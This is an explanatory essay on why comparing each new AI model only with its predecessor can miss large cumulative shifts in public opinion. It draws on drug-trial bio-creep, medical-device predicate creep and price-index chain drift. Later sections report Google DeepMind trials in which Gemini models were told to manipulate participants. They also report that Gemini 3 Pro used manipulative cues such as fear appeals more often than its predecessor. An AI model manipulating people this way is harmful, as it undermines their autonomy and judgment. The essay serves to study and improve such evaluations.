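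To compare the two, let Wₖ be the world in which models 1 to k come out on schedule and model k then stays in use until the survey date. W₀ is the world in which nobody ever deploys an assistant, and Wₙ is the actual world. Let d be a distance between the opinions in two worlds on that date. If d obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour, then

d(Wₙ, W₀) ≤ d(W₁, W₀) + d(W₂, W₁) + … + d(Wₙ, Wₙ₋₁)

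The left side is the total displacement of opinion by all the models. If a designer applies a penalty of λ per unit to each step on the right, the penalties add up to at least λ times the total displacement, even if nobody measures that total. Splitting one large release into ten small ones cannot bring the sum below that amount.

Suppose instead that each release only has to stay within a limit τ of its predecessor, and that nothing carries over from one release to the next. The total displacement can then reach n · τ after n releases, even though every release passes. With a limit of 0.5 points, ten releases that each raise the average by 0.4 points will all pass, and together they raise it by 4 points. A penalty would have applied to all 4 points, while the limit penalizes none of them. This is the ratchet problem, in which each release that passes becomes the baseline for the next and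 nobody tests the total.

The same thing can happen with medicines. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers try to show that a new treatment is not worse than the current one by more than a set margin. A treatment that passes may become the standard for the next trial. *A victim of its own progress*, on drugs that prevent migraine, describes how small losses of effectiveness can build up unnoticed over several generations of drugs, a process called bio-creep. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives an example of four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard. Each trial compares a treatment only with the one before it, so the fourth can pass by being close enough to the third.

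Drug regulators know which direction of change is bad, but opinion can move either way, and neither direction is worse for every policy. The thresholds still work the same way, as do those used to detect fraud. *How to detect a salami slicer* (2020) describes "salami slicing", a fraud in which a thief repeatedly takes amounts too small to stand out, such as one coin from each fare box of a transport agency.

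A penalty on each step accounts for the total change in opinion only under certain conditions, and the choice of d matters most. Squared distances do not satisfy the triangle inequality. One step of 4 points has a squared size of 16, while the squares of ten 0.4-point steps add up to 1.6, so a developer who moved opinion gradually would receive a tenth of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which machine-learning researchers often use to compare distributions, behaves like a squared distance when changes are small, so it has the same weakness.

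The steps also have to join up. The inequality compares all the worlds on one date, but evaluators measure each step around the time it happens. For an agent with the stepwise inaction baseline, early measurements are enough if

d(I(s), I(s′)) ≤ d(s, s′)

where I(s) is, as before, the state that follows s if the agent does nothing. In words, two states that are left alone never move further apart. Any early difference can then only shrink or stay the same by the survey date, and the sum of the steps as measured at the time still covers the total. The vase dropped from a roof breaks this condition, since the difference between a vase in a hand and a vase in the air soon becomes a much larger one. Opinions that fade after a conversation meet it. Opinions that people pass on to one another may not, because a small difference can grow as it spreads.

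The sum must include d(W₁, W₀), the effect of the first model. If a developer starts counting steps at model 2, the sum accounts only for the distance between the actual world and one in which model 1 stayed in use.

The penalty can also be too high. A developer is penalized for two releases even if their effects cancel out, like the agent that took five steps right and five back. The penalty also doesn't rule out any release. A developer will still go ahead with a release that is worth more to it than the penalty, so the only guarantee is that drift is penalized.

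### Adding up the step effects

For averages, the relation between the steps and the total is exact:

Y(Wₙ) − Y(W₀) = [Y(W₁) − Y(W₀)] + [Y(W₂) − Y(W₁)] + … + [Y(Wₙ) − Y(Wₙ₋₁)]

This is a telescoping sum, so the intermediate worlds cancel, as the intermediate distances do in the method of Griffin and colleagues. The left side is the cumulative shift, which is the effect of all releases so far on public opinion compared with a world where none were deployed. On the right, the bracket with W₁ and W₀ is the first model's effect compared with no AI, and the other brackets are step effects.

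Suppose the version released in October was the third model in the running example. On the survey date, the average is 54 with model 3 in use. It would have been 53.8 with model 2 still in use, 53.3 with model 1 still in use, and 51 with no assistants. The cumulative shift is 2.3 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 3 points. A developer who had perfectly measured each model against its predecessor would have found the shifts of 0.5 and 0.2 points but missed the 2.3 points from model 1, which had no predecessor.

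Hackenburg and colleagues' trial gives a real example on a small scale. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by nearly 12 points, and the August 2024 version moved them by a little over 8. An evaluator who saw only the difference between the two would have seen less than a third of the newer version's effect.

The first model's effect must also be measured again for each later survey. In W₁, model 1 stays in use until the survey date, so it has more time to influence people before a later survey. In the case of the five identical models, this bracket grows by 1 point a year while all the others stay at zero.

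Biostatisticians have long used a similar decomposition for patients who receive a series of treatments. A "blip" is the effect of one treatment in the series, given the patient's history and with all later treatments held at a reference level, usually no treatment. The blips accumulate over time into the total effect (Ma, Frauen and Feuerriegel, *DeepBlip*, 2025). *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation* (2015) describes the method as removing the treatments one at a time, starting from the last.

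For assistants, the usual blip uses switching them off as the comparison, rather than keeping the old model. Suppose the average on the survey date would have been 51.8 if the developer had switched the assistants off when model 2 was due, and 53 if it had switched them off when model 3 was due. The blips are 0.8, 1.2 and 1 point. They also add up to 3, but they attribute to each model what happened while it was in use, and no single blip makes up most of the total.

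The reference can be something other than no treatment. *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health* (2016) compares each treatment with the mixture of treatments that people would ordinarily have received at that point, and the sum still telescopes. A developer can therefore use the predecessor as its reference, and the decomposition remains valid as long as the developer keeps every term.

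### When the sum fails in practice

The identity is true by arithmetic, but a developer applying it has only estimates from separate trials, which may not be estimates of the terms in the sum.

The first term is the hardest to recover. A trial today can assign some people to have no conversation with an assistant, but most of them will have already used one or read things that others wrote with its help. Political scientists call this problem pretreatment. *Assessing the Influence of Political Parties on Public Opinion* (Slothuus, 2015) examines experiments that tell some participants which party supports a policy and compare their opinions with those of participants who were not told. If people already know where the party stands, the experiment measures only the effect of hearing it again. In two experiments, Slothuus found that such prior knowledge greatly changed the measured effect,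 especially among people who follow politics. Paradoxically, he notes, researchers are most likely to find no influence when influence outside the experiment is strongest.

A "no conversation" group recruited in 2026 therefore does not represent a world without AI. It can be used to measure what one more conversation does to people who already live among assistants. This is less of a problem for later step effects, because the prior-model baseline is meant to apply to the population as earlier models have left it. But the participants need a typical amount of earlier exposure, and people who sign up for paid online studies may have had more than most.

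Earlier exposure can also distort the sum when researchers test each model on people who have never used one. Suppose models 1 and 2 would both persuade the same tenth of the population and nobody else. In two trials with new participants, each model would have a large effect compared with no conversation. But once model 1 has persuaded that tenth, replacing it with model 2 changes nothing, so adding the two results would count the same people twice. The sum can also be too low, if using the first model makes people trust assistants more and so makes them more open to the second. Linos and Twist (2018), in *Diverse Pre-Treatment Effects in Survey Experiments*, found that earlier exposure through the mass media can lead researchers to underestimate or overestimate the effect of presenting an issue in a particular way.

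Adding results from different groups of participants can mislead even without any earlier exposure. If a developer tests model 2 on paying subscribers and finds 0.5 points, then tests model 3 on free users and finds 0.2, the sum of 0.7 describes neither group. Statisticians have the same problem when they link drug trials. According to *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* (Julious, 2011), the comparison drug must have the same effect against a placebo in the new trial as in the old one, and both trials need essentially the same kind of patients and the same main outcome. For opinion trials, having the same main outcome means asking the same questions. If researchers asked about a carbon tax in one year and a carbon tax with a rebate in another, the two changes have no common unit, so their sum is meaningless.

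Short follow-up affects every term in the identity. The identity holds only if each step effect is measured on the final survey date, perhaps years after the release, but a trial may end after a few weeks. After the trial ends, the effect may fade, or it may grow because the two models would have continued to influence people differently.

One way round this is to project long-term effects from short-term ones, using records of what happened after earlier treatments. In *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments*, Battocchi, Dillon and colleagues (2021) warn that a simple projection can attribute the effects of later treatments to an early one. In their example, a firm makes a series of investments in its customers, and a customer who receives one is likely to receive more. Part of the later growth in sales comes from the later investments, but the projection attributes it to the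 early one as well.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI models. Suppose records show that an old version moved people by 1 point and that they were 3 points higher a year later, but 2 of those points came from newer versions they had used since. An evaluator who applied this 3-to-1 ratio to a new model would overstate its lasting effect threefold. Adding the step effects of later releases would then count their influence twice. Battocchi and colleagues remove the effects of later treatments from the old records before making the projection. Their method assumes that short-term changes capture everything that matters for the long term, and that the link between the two does not change over time.

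Estimating the terms from ordinary usage records, without a trial, requires further assumptions, and Ma and colleagues list the standard ones. One, called overlap, is that people with any given history had some chance of receiving each treatment. This fails after a developer retires a model, because the records then contain no one still using it to compare with. Another is that, once researchers account for a person's recorded history, nothing that affects the outcome also influences which treatment the person gets. This could fail if people who have grown to trust an assistant for reasons no record captures both upgrade sooner and change their minds more easily.

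Even a randomised trial with a group kept on the old model can understate a step effect, since people in that group may use the new model at work or in another app. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that when people are analysed by assigned group, a crossover of only 10% can raise the chance of declaring an inferior treatment acceptable from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Crossover makes the two groups more alike, so it is easier to pass a test that requires the difference between them to be small.

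## How small steps between releases add up

A developer can avoid many of these errors by asking the same questions every time, recruiting people with typical experience of AI, and keeping each participant on the assigned model. It could still approve every release and miss a large change in public opinion.

### Ten steps of one point

Average support for the imaginary policy is 50 before the first release. Each of ten releases then raises it by 1 point compared with keeping the previous model, and the increases last, so support ends at 60. At every release, the developer gives the new model to 300 people and leaves another 300 on the old one. The standard deviation of people's answers (roughly, their typical distance from the average) is 25 points.

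Two groups of 300 would differ a little by chance even if both used the same model. The standard error describes how large such chance differences usually are:

25 × √(1/300 + 1/300) ≈ 2.04 points

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 4 points. If a new model changes nothing, chance produces a difference that large in 5% of trials. If the new model adds 1 point, about 8% of trials produce a significant difference, and roughly one in eleven of those differences is in the wrong direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 1-point effect, the developer would need about 9,800 people in each group.

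A real difference can therefore exist even when a trial finds "no significant difference". If the developer measures a difference of exactly 1 point, the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the result, runs from −3 to 5. Because that range includes both zero and 4, the trial was too small to show whether the models differ, and the developer has no good basis for treating the result as a pass.

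Adding up the ten results doesn't help much. The errors of independent trials partly cancel, but the standard error of the sum still grows with the square root of the number of trials, to 2.04 × √10 ≈ 6.5 points. The estimated total would typically be 10 ± 12.7 points, which is compatible with no change. The developer could instead run one trial with a fixed anchor, a reference point that stays the same from release to release. If that trial compared the tenth model with whatever people used before the first release, again with 300 people in each group, the estimate would typically be 10 ± 4.0 points. It would give a more precise estimate with 600 people than the ten separate trials give with 6,000.

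The usual remedy for the noise is an equivalence test. The developer chooses a margin in advance, say 2 points, and approves the model only if the whole confidence interval lies between −2 and 2. With 300 people in each group, the interval is 8 points wide, so no model could pass. The test therefore removes the incentive to run small trials.

With 10,000 people in each group, the interval shrinks to about ± 0.7. A model that adds 1 point would then typically get a result between 0.3 and 1.7. The trial shows that the model moves opinion, but the model still passes because the movement is smaller than the margin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the same outcome in its guidance on drug trials, where a new drug can be measurably worse than the old one and still meet the standard.

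All ten releases can pass in this way while support still rises by 10 points in total. This is the simplest form of the ratchet problem, and better statistics at each step don't solve it. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* reports a similar concern among critics, that successive trials of this kind could gradually lead to accepting ever smaller benefits.

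The developer could tighten the margin, but it would need a margin of 0.2 points per release to guarantee a total below 2 points over ten releases. Even if all the models were identical, it would need about 330,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of passing, compared with 3,300 for a margin of 2 points.

Large samples also can't make up for a careless trial. *Through the looking glass* explains that a trial unable to tell a good treatment from a useless one will probably fail if it aims to show a difference, but may succeed if it aims to show there isn't one. If participants barely read what the models write, the groups using the old and new models will look alike, and the new model will pass.

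### Steady influence

Small steps at least leave something to detect. Suppose instead that every model has the same stance on the policy, 70 out of 100, and that in each period between releases the public average closes a tenth of the gap between itself and 70. It rises from 50 to 52, then to 53.8, then to 55.4. After t periods it is

70 − 20 × 0.9ᵗ

which comes to about 63 after ten periods. As with the five identical models in the previous section, every step effect is zero. The rate of a tenth is invented, and real people don't all drift towards one number, but the step effects would be zero at any other rate too.

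A change in a model's stance affects average opinion slowly. If the developer replaces a model whose stance is 70 with one whose stance is 72, average opinion after one period is only 0.2 points higher than it would have been. If the new model stayed in use, it would eventually raise the average by 2 points, so a one-period trial would measure only a tenth of the full effect.

### A moving reference

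A developer could try to avoid taking a stance by tuning each model to match public opinion. Suppose it surveys the public before every release and aims for the average, but a flaw in training always makes the model score 5 points too high. In each period, public opinion again moves a tenth of the way toward the model's position.

The first model has a stance of 55 and moves the average from 50 to 50.5. The average in the next survey is 50.5, so the second model has a stance of 55.5 and moves the average to 51. Support rises by half a point per period as long as releases continue, reaching 55 after ten periods and 60 after twenty. If the developer had kept aiming at the original 50, every model would have had a stance of 55, and opinion would have levelled off there.

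The obvious checks all look reassuring. Each model is 5 points from public opinion, just as its predecessor was at its own release. The stances of successive models differ by half a point. The step effect over one period is 0.05 points, since the average would have reached 50.95 instead of 51 if the first model had stayed in place. The drift is visible only when models are compared with the original survey. The tenth model's stance is 59.5, nearly 10 points from where the public started.

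Without the 5-point error, the average would stay at 50, but people might still become more alike, as in the earlier example of two people at 20 and 80. If everyone moves a tenth of the way towards the average each period, the gap between those two shrinks from 60 points to about 21 after ten periods.

### When the total stays small

Small steps can mostly cancel out. If each release is equally likely to raise or lower support by 1 point, independently of the others, the typical net change is √10, or about 3 points, after ten releases and about 6 points after forty. But successive models from one company may not be that independent. They often share training data and methods, and whatever made one model lean in a direction may well affect the next.

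Effects can also fade. In the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 60% of GPT-4o's effect disappeared within a month. Suppose a new model came out every month and shifted opinion once, by 1 point, and that 60% of the accumulated shift faded before the next release. The total would level off at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 points, however many releases followed.

Fading does less to limit the influence of models that people keep using. In the example with a constant stance of 70, suppose opinion also moves three tenths of the way back to 50 each period. The average then settles at 55, where the movements toward 70 and toward 50 balance. That is much less than 70, but it lasts as long as people use the models, and every step effect is still zero.

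### More releases and more developers

A developer can also make each step smaller without changing where opinion ends up. The table shows what happens if the developer moves opinion by a total of 10 points over one, ten or forty releases and tests each release with 300 people per group.

| Releases | Effect of each | Chance that a trial finds a significant difference | Sum of all the trials | One comparison with a fixed anchor |
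|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | over 99% | 10 ± 4.0 | 10 ± 4.0 |
| 10 | 1 point | 8% | 10 ± 12.7 | 10 ± 4.0 |
| 40 | 0.25 points | 5.2% | 10 ± 25.3 | 10 ± 4.0 |

With forty releases, each trial is almost as likely to give a false positive when nothing has changed as it is to detect the real effect. Limiting the true size of each step fails too, because a rule that allows half a point per release would block the single large release and all ten 1-point releases but let all forty of the smallest through. The developer may not intend this, and may simply release more often for commercial reasons and find that its models pass more easily.

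Small shifts also add up across developers. If five companies each have a fifth of the users, and each releases a model that shifts its own users' average opinion by 1 point in the same direction, then each company moves the national average by 0.2 points and together they move it by 1 point.

In AI policy, a system's marginal risk is the risk it adds to that from systems already available. A limit on marginal risk can let total risk grow faster as the number of developers rises. Suppose each company may release a model that moves opinion by up to half a point more than the most influential model on the market. If one company releases one model a year, the largest effect on the market can grow by half a point a year. If ten companies take turns and each releases one model a year, it can grow by 5 points a year, even though every company keeps to the limit.

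### Almost as good as the last drug

Drug regulators have worried about this pattern for decades. The US Government Accountability Office's report *New Drug Approval* (2010) notes that the FDA advised companies as early as 1992 on how to avoid bio-creep, the gradual loss of effectiveness over a chain of non-inferiority trials.

Researchers compare new drugs with old ones mainly for ethical reasons. They can't give a placebo to people with a deadly infection when an effective antibiotic exists. But a trial with no placebo group doesn't measure what would happen without treatment. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) warns that similar results can mean either that both drugs worked or that neither did.

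The closest parallel to AI releases is in cardiology. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* describes the risk of bio-creep, a gradual loss of effectiveness over generations, in heart valves and stents (small tubes that hold arteries open). The risk arises when researchers test each generation only against the previous one and allow some loss every time.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) used simulations in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* to find out how often such a chain goes wrong. They ran 1,000 chains of 11 trials for each set of assumptions. The first trial in each chain compared a drug with a placebo, and each of the other ten compared a new drug with the current standard. A new drug passed if the data showed that it kept at least half of the standard's effect.

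Bio-creep was rare as long as each drug worked equally well in every trial. Even when most candidates were much weaker than the first drug, an ineffective one got through in at most 6% of chains. This was partly because the standard in the simulation was usually the drug with the best estimated effect so far, so a slightly worse newcomer didn't replace it. It also helped that the analysis estimated each drug's effect against a placebo by adding up the results along the chain, and accounted for the uncertainty added by each link.

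The running total became unreliable when the patients changed. In one version, the share of patients who could benefit from this type of drug fell steadily from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. Ineffective drugs then passed in up to 16.3% of chains, and harmful ones in up to 4.9%. Bigger trials helped less than they had when the drugs' effects were constant. With the largest trials, ineffective drugs still passed in up to 10.2% of chains, compared with 1% under constant effects. When the analysis ignored the uncertainty in earlier results, ineffective drugs passed in up to 48% of chains.

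Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined one set of chains with changing patients. The first ineffective drug typically appeared around the ninth trial. This was more common when the original placebo trial had overestimated the first drug's effect, because every later estimate built on that one. A developer that adds up step effects could make the same error if its estimate for the first model were wrong.

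Evidence from real trials is less direct. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected the margins from 174 trials and simulated how well they would filter out treatments that were worse than the standard. If 69% of the candidates were worse, then on average 52% of those that passed would be worse. If half of the candidates were worse, the figure would be 36%. The margins therefore filter out some of the worse treatments, but whether treatments get worse on average depends on the quality of the candidates, which Gladstone and Vach had to assume.

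GAO looked for bio-creep among drugs that the FDA had approved. Of 175 applications for new kinds of drug submitted between 2002 and 2009, the FDA had approved 18 on the basis of non-inferiority trials. FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010) reported that GAO found no evidence of bio-creep. That is only mildly reassuring, because GAO says that nobody can tell whether bio-creep has occurred without a placebo group. More reassuringly, FDA officials told GAO that after a new drug passes, later trials will most likely keep using the original comparison drug unless the newer one has proved superior.

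The FDA corrects for this drift mainly by tying the margin to evidence from outside the chain. In its 2016 guidance, it tells companies to estimate the old drug's effect from past trials, preferably placebo-controlled ones, and to use a cautious figure, typically the lower end of the confidence interval. The new drug must then keep a set share of that effect, often half.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson apply a rule of this kind to docetaxel, a lung cancer drug. In its original trial, patients who did not get the drug had bad outcomes at an estimated 1.78 times the rate of those who did, with a confidence interval from 1.14 to 2.86. The cautious estimate is the low end, 1.14. To keep half of that effect, a successor's rate of bad outcomes could be at most about 7% higher than docetaxel's. A trial with 400 such outcomes is still fairly noisy, so the successor would pass only if docetaxel's observed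 rate were at least about 14% higher than its own.

Other proposals change what a new drug is compared with. D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003), in *Non-inferiority trials*, call bio-creep a real possibility but one that is easy to address by always comparing with the best available treatment. That advice doesn't carry over to public opinion, where no model is "best" in the way a drug can be. The proposal in *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* carries over more easily because it only requires all the trials in a network to share one consistent comparison drug.

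Researchers can also test every version at once. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* does this to find how far doctors can shorten a course of treatment. It compares all the durations in a single trial because repeatedly testing and adopting slightly shorter courses risks bio-creep. For the ten AI releases above, a trial with eleven groups of 300 would need 3,300 people instead of 6,000. If the developer could still run the old versions, the trial would measure the difference between the first and last as precisely as the direct comparison did.

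### Devices with 95 ancestors

Many medical devices reach US patients without any clinical trial. Under the 510(k) process, a manufacturer has to show the FDA that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, which is a device that was on the market before 1976 or has legally entered it since. The predicate may itself have been cleared through 510(k). Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, describe what researchers call predicate creep, where a series of small changes can end in a device that is nothing like the last one for which anyone produced scientific evidence.

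The chains can be long. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors across about seven generations, counting the predicates of its predicates and so on. One mesh had 165 ancestors. These counts are too low because the records for some devices didn't name a predicate.

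The 510(k) process let a dangerous device through in at least one well-known case, although a long ancestry doesn't in itself make a device dangerous. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) found 95 devices in the ancestry of the ASR XL hip implant. As Lefkovich and Rothenberg explain, the implant combined three features that the FDA had accepted in different predicates. No clinical trial had tested the combination. According to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), metal-on-metal implants often had repeat surgery rates at least four times those of traditional hip replacements.

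The implant's high rate of repeat surgery became evident after nine months, when an Australian registry compared the implant with all other conventional hip replacements. This account comes from the researchers who traced the implant's ancestry, as quoted by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. Comparing the implant only with its own predicates could not have shown whether the whole family of implants was performing badly.

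The process doesn't even guarantee that the predicate is safe. Rita Redberg, the senior researcher on the hip study, told UCSF that manufacturers can still use some recalled devices as predicates. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a recalled predicate. Redberg proposes requiring randomised trials of high-risk devices.

Lefkovich and Rothenberg suggest looking for changes of product category along the whole chain, which takes less work. They tried this on the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, and found 50 devices in 15 categories among the robot and its ancestors, including freezing probes and one device from the category for surgical sponges. They take this as evidence of predicate creep. The category changes show where to look more closely, but they don't show that the robot is unsafe. They also say that in most cases, laboratory tests and other non-clinical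 checks control the risk from small changes.

### Price indices that fall when prices don't

Drugs and devices may themselves get worse, but a running total can also drift when nothing has changed, as can happen with price indices. Statistical agencies often build an index by chaining, which means calculating the price change from each period to the next and multiplying the results.

In a simple example, shoppers spend equal amounts on coffee and tea in week 1. The price of tea stays the same throughout. In week 2, the shop halves the price of coffee and people stock up, so coffee's share of spending rises from 50% to 70%. In week 3, coffee returns to its old price, but people still have plenty at home and its share falls to 10%. In week 4, everyone shops as they did in week 1.

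One common formula weights each price change by the item's average share of spending in the two weeks it compares. The halving gets a weight of 60% and lowers the index from 100 to 66. The doubling gets a weight of only 40%, so it raises the index only to 87. The index is still 87 in week 4, although both prices are the same as in week 1. After four such sales it would be 57. If people instead kept buying extra coffee after the sale ended, the index would drift upwards.

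Economists call this error chain drift, and in supermarket data it can be very large. In *Scanner data, time aggregation and the construction of price indexes*, Ivancic, Diewert and Fox varied the length of the periods they chained together for 19 categories of supermarket goods. With formulas that use spending in both periods, as in the coffee example, this choice changed the estimated price movement by between 0.28% and 29.73%. With a simpler formula, the largest difference was over 46,000%. Monthly links, and in some cases quarterly ones, were too frequent to remove the downward drift. In *Chain Drift Problem and Multilateral Indices* (2021), Diewert writes that chained indices built from such data typically show trends too large to be credible.

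In the coffee example, the changes don't cancel out because coffee counts for more when its price falls than when it rises. A developer that adds up step effects could have the same problem if, say, heavy users made up more of the sample when one model raised support than when the next one lowered it. The sum would then show a rise even if public opinion had returned to where it began.

Ivancic and colleagues proposed a multilateral index, which compares every period with every other. To get from week 1 to week 4, their method averages the direct comparison and every comparison that goes through one other week. In the coffee example, all of these give 100, so the index correctly returns to its starting value. Economists had developed such methods to compare prices between countries, which have no natural order for chaining. By 2017 the Netherlands and New Zealand were using them for part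 of their consumer price indices, according to *Substitution Bias in Multilateral Methods for CPI Construction using Scanner Data* (Diewert and Fox, 2017).

The correction gets harder to maintain because each new month must be added to an existing series. Ivancic and colleagues recalculate the index over a rolling window of recent periods and splice the newest result onto the old figures. Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2022) note that this can bring back some chain drift, though not the explosive kind. Economists still had no universally accepted way to build an index from such data when Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2025) compared the leading methods on 178 categories of goods.

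## What developers and regulators compare new models with

It matters a lot what developers compare a new AI model with at release, because the comparison is harder to redo later. Economists can recalculate an old price index from supermarkets' sales records, but nobody can go back and survey people's past opinions.

Google DeepMind is one of the few developers to publish trials of whether its models change people's minds. In September 2025, it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for deciding when a model needs extra precautions (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model crosses the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Two months later, the company released its Gemini 3 Pro model and reported how far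 the model was from that threshold.

### Gemini 3 Pro against the cards and against its predecessor

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a trial with 610 people in the UK. In the trial, 421 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that the company had told to win them over to a particular position. The company had also given the chatbot a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 people, the non-AI control group, read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same position. Everyone rated their opinion before and after. The researchers also recorded whether people were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

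Google DeepMind reports the results as odds ratios. If 20% of the people who read the cards change sides, their odds of changing sides are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 47% of the people who talked to the chatbot change sides, their odds are 47 to 53, or about 0.9, and the odds ratio is about 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6. A ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot did no better than the cards.

The company tested both Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each did significantly better than the cards on most measures, but the trial found no significant difference between the two models. If Google DeepMind had published only the comparison between the models, readers would not have learned that both were more persuasive than a set of written arguments.

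The trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between the models. Suppose the 421 people were split equally between the two models and half of each group initially disagreed with the chatbot, leaving about 105 people per model who could change sides. If 50% of them switched after talking to the old model, about 63% would have had to switch after talking to the new one for the difference to be statistically significant.

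One measure did change between versions: the frequency of manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear. Google DeepMind counted these cues in the trial's conversations and in simulated ones where another chatbot played a user with a decision to make. Gemini 3 Pro produced them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when it was encouraged to manipulate the user and when it was told only to help the user decide. The company saw no evidence that the increase made the model more effective, and said it would keep monitoring it.

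Google DeepMind based its decision mainly on how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed, because its threshold concerns what a malicious user could achieve. The results were far below the level that would have triggered an alert. Measuring these changes is a reasonable way to judge misuse, but a person who asks Gemini for help with a decision also has reason to care how often it uses scare tactics, even if they usually fail.

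### What the cards hold constant

The flashcards are useful because they can stay the same when the model changes. If a developer tested the five identical models from the earlier example against the same cards, it would find the same large effect each time instead of zero.

Google DeepMind's larger study, with 10,101 people, shows how much the results depend on the cards. Akbulut and colleagues aimed to explain the methods behind the Gemini 3 Pro results and to extend them. Google DeepMind (2026) describes such evaluations as the foundation for how it tests its models for manipulation. The study's nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. Akbulut and colleagues assigned about a third of the participants to the cards, a third to a model with a hidden goal, and a third to a model that also had instructions to manipulate.

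The researchers tried to attach real consequences to people's opinions. In the policy experiments, participants could give part of a guaranteed bonus (£3 in the UK) to a non-profit that campaigned for their side. The non-profit was invented, and the researchers told participants so afterwards. In finance, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small bonus on that choice. In health, they chose between two made-up food supplements and could swap some of their bonus for a trial supply.

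Gemini 3 Pro was most effective in finance and least effective in health. In finance, it beat the cards at changing people's allocations and at getting them to stake money. On public policy, it changed more beliefs than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition, but it had no significant effect on donations.

The controls differed by topic, so the results don't necessarily show that people are harder to manipulate about their health. The policy cards presented their arguments as summaries of search results, and the finance cards presented theirs as analysts' opinions. The health cards presented theirs as reviews by ordinary people who had tried the supplements, which may be why they were so persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, so the model may account for part of the difference.

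The same problem can arise between releases. Suppose that in the first trial the cards persuade 20% of people to change sides and the model persuades 47%, for an odds ratio of 3.6. A year later the developer tests the next model on new participants, or with rewritten cards, and this time the cards persuade 30%. If the published odds ratio is again 3.6, the new model has persuaded 61%, which is 14 percentage points more than its predecessor. To rule this out, a reader needs the raw percentages for both groups as well as the ratio.

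An odds ratio also can't be converted into points of opinion change. Akbulut and colleagues counted participants who started on the opposite side from the model as "flipping" if they crossed the midpoint of 50, and measured whether those who were neutral or already on its side strengthened their belief. A move from 49 to 51 therefore counts as a flip, but a move from 0 to 49 doesn't count as a change on either measure. If a model moved every firm opponent of a policy from 10 to 45, average opinion in that group would rise by 35 points with no flips.

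Results from one country do not carry over to another. Outcomes differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or the US. On public policy, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often than UK and US participants but were more willing to sign and to donate. All the participants in the Gemini 3 Pro release trial lived in the UK.

The cards have another limitation as a stand-in for a world without AI. They argue for one side, as the model does, so the comparison removes whatever part of the model's influence comes simply from presenting one-sided arguments. It measures only the advantage of a conversation over written arguments, which Hackenburg and colleagues found to be far smaller than its advantage over no conversation. A developer concerned about propagandists has good reason to subtract the effect of written arguments, since propagandists could print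 leaflets without AI, but one concerned about total change in public opinion should subtract it only if people would otherwise have read such arguments.

Akbulut and colleagues call what they measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy", the phrase used in the Gemini 3 Pro report, because a person may have changed their mind in response to a fair argument, a manipulative one, or both. They tried to separate the two, with mixed results. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or made the person doubt what was going on around them. These are correlations, and a model may be more likely to appeal to guilt when a person is proving hard to persuade.

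### A ratio of 3.6, twice

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the model changed beliefs more effectively than a non-AI baseline but did not reach the alert threshold. Its maximum odds ratio was 3.6, "the same as Gemini 3 Pro".

This is better than comparing a release only with its predecessor, since it gives the distance from a non-AI control and shows that the distance hasn't grown. But 3.6 is the highest of several ratios. Two models can have the same highest ratio while one is more persuasive on every other measure, or they can reach it on different measures. The highest of several noisy estimates also tends to be too high, by an amount that depends on how many there are and how noisy they are. The card doesn't include the other ratios or a margin of error.

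In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger thezvi complained that Google had run its frontier safety tests but published only a quick summary. Manipulation takes up one row of a table in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, about three pages in the Gemini 3 Pro report, and about fifteen pages in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026).

The Gemini 3.1 Pro card also includes automated content safety tests, which check how well a model follows Google's content policies and how it phrases its refusals. Google DeepMind reports each score only as a change from the model's predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, and all five changes are smaller than 0.4 percentage points. The company warns that it has improved the tests, so the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

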